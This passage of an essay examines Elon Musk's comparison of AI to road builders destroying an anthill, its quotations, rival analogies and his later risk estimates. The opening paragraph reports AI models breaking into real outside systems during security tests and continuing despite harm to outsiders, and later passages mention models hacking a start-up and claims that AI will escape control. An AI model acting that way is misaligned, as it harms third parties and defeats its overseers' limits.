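Pinker's confidence in testing is harder to defend after 2026. In September of that year, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Its checks before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this serious. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and kept pursuing the task when this could harm others. This resembles the indifference in Musk's comparison, because the models gave too little weight to the harm to outsiders. But it falls well short of what Musk described,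 because the models stuck to their assigned exercises and concealed nothing, and no one's survival was at stake. One model also stopped when it realised its target was real, though it carried on in most reruns.

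## How has the remark been quoted, and does Musk still hold the view?

Musk does not appear to have withdrawn the anthill remark. By 2026 he was building AI himself and expected it to turn out well, but he still said there was a risk. In October 2025 he described an AI killing everyone to achieve its goal. Journalists have mostly quoted his other metaphors for AI rather than the anthill.

From the first week, news reports preferred Musk's other lines to the anthill. Live Science put the "immortal dictator" in its headline and opened by asking readers to picture their least favourite world leader as a network of computers. It quoted the anthill only in the eighth paragraph, and Fortune's report left it out. A villain such as a dictator suits a headline, while the anthill makes a duller news story because its point is that the road builders aren't villains.

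Live Science credited Paine's film and kept the "if" in Musk's sentence. Its reporter presented the dictator as a warning, calling it one of the "darker scenarios" ahead if research continued without serious regulation.

That same month, Péter Marton quoted the remark in a blog post, *The AI logic bomb problem*, linking to a video but not naming the film. He thought the argument wasn't new but was "so clearly formulated here that really everyone should understand it". His version includes both the opening sentence, which Live Science only paraphrased, and "no hard feelings", which Fox Business dropped. This is good evidence that Musk said both. Marton also presented the remark as describing a risk, something that "could potentially go wrong". He added that people are quite capable of setting goals that turn other people into obstacles, so the conflict need not be between AI and all of humanity.

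The New York Times cut the most from the remark in the title of its 2020 podcast episode, keeping only the point about hatred and dropping the ants, the road and the film. That title is still the most accurate short version because it makes no prediction. Quoting only the words "will destroy humanity" could turn the remark into a forecast, but none of these writers did that.

Quotations of the anthill remark dated after 2020 are hard to find. When journalists revisited Musk's old warnings in 2026, they tended to choose others. *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), TechRadar's quote of the day for 30 July, featured a line that was nearly twelve years old. The same month, The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked Musk whether he had changed his mind, and reminded him of a milder comparison than the anthill, his expectation that people would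 become "pet Labradors" at best. He answered that Labradors are "pretty happy creatures".

### Highways and skyscrapers

Other people have made the same comparison, and readers can easily mistake their versions for quotations of Musk. Ilya Sutskever, who founded OpenAI with Musk and others, is widely quoted as saying in the documentary *iHuman* that people are fond of animals but don't ask their permission before building a highway. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ilya* (2023), which reposts the Guardian's description of the footage, dates the interviews to between 2016 and 2019. The description doesn't mention the highway, so the exact wording and date of the remark are uncertain, and Sutskever may have made it before or after Paine's film came out.

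The two men worked on the same project for part of that time, so either could have heard the image from the other, but there is no evidence of this. Sutskever's complaint is also different. Most animals survive a new highway, but they have no say in where it goes. People could be in the same position under an AI that never killed anyone.

Yudkowsky came closer to Musk's comparison in 2025, while promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Soares. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that people who put up a skyscraper on the site of an ant heap are "not trying to kill the ants" and only want the building. In 2008 he had written about an AI that wants our atoms, but in this version we are merely on the site. Nothing connects the line to Musk. It is closer to Harris's image of ants and a new building, and Yudkowsky had been making the underlying argument for longer than either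 Musk or Harris.

In the blog post *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport complained that Yudkowsky never explained in the interview how anyone would build a superintelligent machine. He compared Yudkowsky to a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. Newport is disputing the premise that AI will become that powerful, and he doesn't argue that a superintelligence would spare us. One commenter replied that if thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, people ought to be discussing fences, which seems right. Newport also relied on the weakness of coding models, which he said struggled to produce anything beyond basic demos, but that is no longer true.

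### Ten to twenty per cent

In 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a slowdown in AI development. The same year he founded xAI, an AI company that makes the chatbot Grok and later became part of SpaceX. His public estimates since then have been mostly hopeful, though he still sees a serious risk of a bad outcome. On Joe Rogan's podcast in early 2025 he said the outcome would be "either super awesome or super bad", with a good one more likely, according to Muskwiki's *Joe Rogan 2281*.

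Musk has also put a number on the risk, which his 2018 and 2020 remarks did not include. Minton Beddoes recalled that on Senator Ted Cruz's podcast in 2025, Musk had put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) reported that Cruz was still repeating the figure in September 2026.

Musk can hold this estimate, and so expect a good outcome, while still believing what he said about the ants. If an AI with humanity in its way would almost certainly destroy us, as he supposed in the film, then a 15% chance of destruction means about a 15% chance that such a conflict arises. The chance of that conflict would be lower if some of the killer robots were following a person's orders.

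At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, quotes him as then saying he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". He also called the pace of progress "a little terrifying". His wish to see it happen is no reason to think that it will go well, and if AI did to humanity what road builders do to an anthill, he wouldn't live to see much of it.

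The clearest sign that Musk still accepts the indifference argument comes from a later appearance on Rogan's show, which Smart (2025) dates to 31 October 2025 in *Elon Musk Claims 'Straight, White Men' Could Be Executed By AI*. Musk complained that companies were training political dogma into their models, and imagined a very powerful AI that had learned that nothing is worse than misgendering someone. In the transcript, Speak AI's *#2404*, he reasons that "if you eliminate all humans, then no one can get misgendered".

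The example is a jab at his political opponents, but it has the same structure as the anthill remark. The AI has a goal, people's existence is in the way, and it removes them without hating anyone. The example improves on the anthill remark in one respect, because Musk explains that the AI got its bad goal from people rewarding the wrong answers in training.

### Ants and chimpanzees

In that conversation Musk also said that nobody would ultimately control a digital superintelligence, "any more than, say, a chimp would have control over humans". He thought the values people build into it were what mattered, above all that it should be "maximally truth seeking". In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) he added curiosity and said that an AI with both qualities "will foster humanity". He used the chimpanzees again to explain why people would no longer be in charge.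 In a fuller version of the comparison, humans could kill every chimpanzee but have chosen to keep them. People attribute this version to one of his conversations with Rogan, but it is unclear which episode it comes from.

Chimpanzees and ants are both far weaker than we are, but the two comparisons differ in what the stronger party values. The curious AI finds people interesting and therefore has a reason to keep us, whereas the road builder has no use for the ants and gives their survival no weight. If Musk is right that a curious AI would value us, one premise of the indifference argument is false for that AI, so the argument doesn't apply to it, but he hasn't refuted the argument itself.

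Truth-seeking would do little to protect humanity, since knowing all about ants wouldn't stop the road builder. The protection would have to come from curiosity, which is a weaker safeguard than Musk suggests. Someone who is curious about a species needs only some of its members alive, and has no particular reason to make them happy. Scientists found chimpanzees so interesting that they kept them in laboratories for decades.

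Our interest in chimpanzees hasn't protected them from development either. They are endangered, partly because people clear their forests for farms, timber and mines. Most of the people clearing the forests don't hate chimpanzees, and many may like them. Chimpanzees can therefore fit both of Musk's comparisons at once, because they fascinate some people and are in the way of others.

Axios's *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* reports on a television interview Musk gave in 2018, seven months after Paine's film. He said that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed them into "a very small habitat". He said the survivors live in zoos, or in jungles so restricted that they are like big cages, and called that "one possible outcome for us". By 2026 he was using the same animals in a cheerful account of the future. Chimpanzees' circumstances hadn't improved in between,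 so the change must be in what he expects the AI to want.

Musk told Minton Beddoes that people should try to make sure AI "cares about humanity" and wants us to prosper, then said, "I think it probably will be." He only sketched his reason for expecting this. He is now hopeful that alignment will succeed, but that hope was always compatible with the anthill comparison.

### "Let's enjoy the ride"

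Minton Beddoes asked him whether he had changed his view. "I still think there's risk associated with AI and robots," he said. "It's not zero." But his attitude to the risk had changed. He could see no way to stop AI, he thought people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if they had one, and his philosophy was now "let's enjoy the ride".

When she asked if he still put the danger at 10 to 20%, he didn't give a number. He talked about the heat death of the universe and said that in the long run we're all dead. She then asked whether he would board one of his own rockets at those odds. "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it," he replied. This doesn't answer her, since people have far more influence over AI, which they are building, than over the end of the universe. Later in the interview, though, he said he could go from exhilaration to terror about AI within a day.

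Musk made the same joke at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in mid-September 2026. Asked about claims that AI could destroy humanity, he said he didn't want to disappoint anyone but we would all die one day anyway, according to Haberler's *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceği" iddialarına esprili yanıt* (2026), a Turkish report. He added that it would be bad if an AI took over military systems and ordered a nuclear launch.

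Musk also proposed that AI companies let competitors test new models before release, since rivals understand the technology and have a strong incentive to warn of dangers. *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), a report from the Shanghai outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), also covers his reaction to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called for slower development. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, then explained that he agreed about the seriousness of the risk but not with the whole plan for slowing down. His agreement about the risk suggests that he still accepts the argument behind the anthill remark.

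In October Musk revised one of his old images. In 2014 he had hoped that humanity was not just the boot loader for digital superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he now thought serving as the boot loader could count as success if superintelligence spread beyond Earth, though he was still concerned about safety. Humanity becoming "redundant", in I. J. Good's word, was now something like an achievement. Musk has not revised the anthill comparison in a similar way, and it is difficult to see how he could, because nothing good happens to the ants in it.

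### Why he builds it anyway

In his explanation to The Economist, Musk admitted that his attempts to make AI safer had sped it up. He said he had long declined to take part in AI, then helped to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, which, he said, became the leader in the field. "All roads lead to acceleration of AI," he concluded, and he could either be sad about it or "join the club".

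In August 2026 Musk gave a more ambitious reason to the staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. He told them that AI would inevitably escape human control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before anyone else. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, replied that this "makes zero sense", because it hardly matters who builds AI first if nobody can control it.

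Landymore concludes too quickly here. Musk had told Rogan that the values people put into an AI matter even if they can't control it afterwards, and on that view the first builder might decide whether humanity ends up as the chimpanzees or the ants. The reasoning is coherent, but it depends on Musk's company, xAI, being better than its rivals at instilling good values, and its record is poor. The day before the Grok 4 launch, its chatbot Grok posted attacks on Jews on Musk's social network and called itself "MechaHitler". Hetzner judged that Musk had put speed ahead of safety to catch up with OpenAI. A LessWrong commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), similarly refers to safety at xAI, "or the lack thereof".

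Critics also pointed to the timing of the Economist interview, which Musk recorded the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked a start-up during a security test. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) presented the disclosure as undermining him. The disclosure counts more against his belief that AI will probably care about us than against his views on control, because he already expected people to lose control.

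His business interests make his optimism harder to assess. At the All-In Summit he mocked OpenAI and Anthropic for telling people there was a 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity and then asking investors how many shares they would like. He had given odds of 10 to 20% himself, and had since taken SpaceX public with a prospectus that, in Minton Beddoes's reading, attributed most future revenue to AI. By November he was ridiculing Anthropic's fears again while the company was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026).
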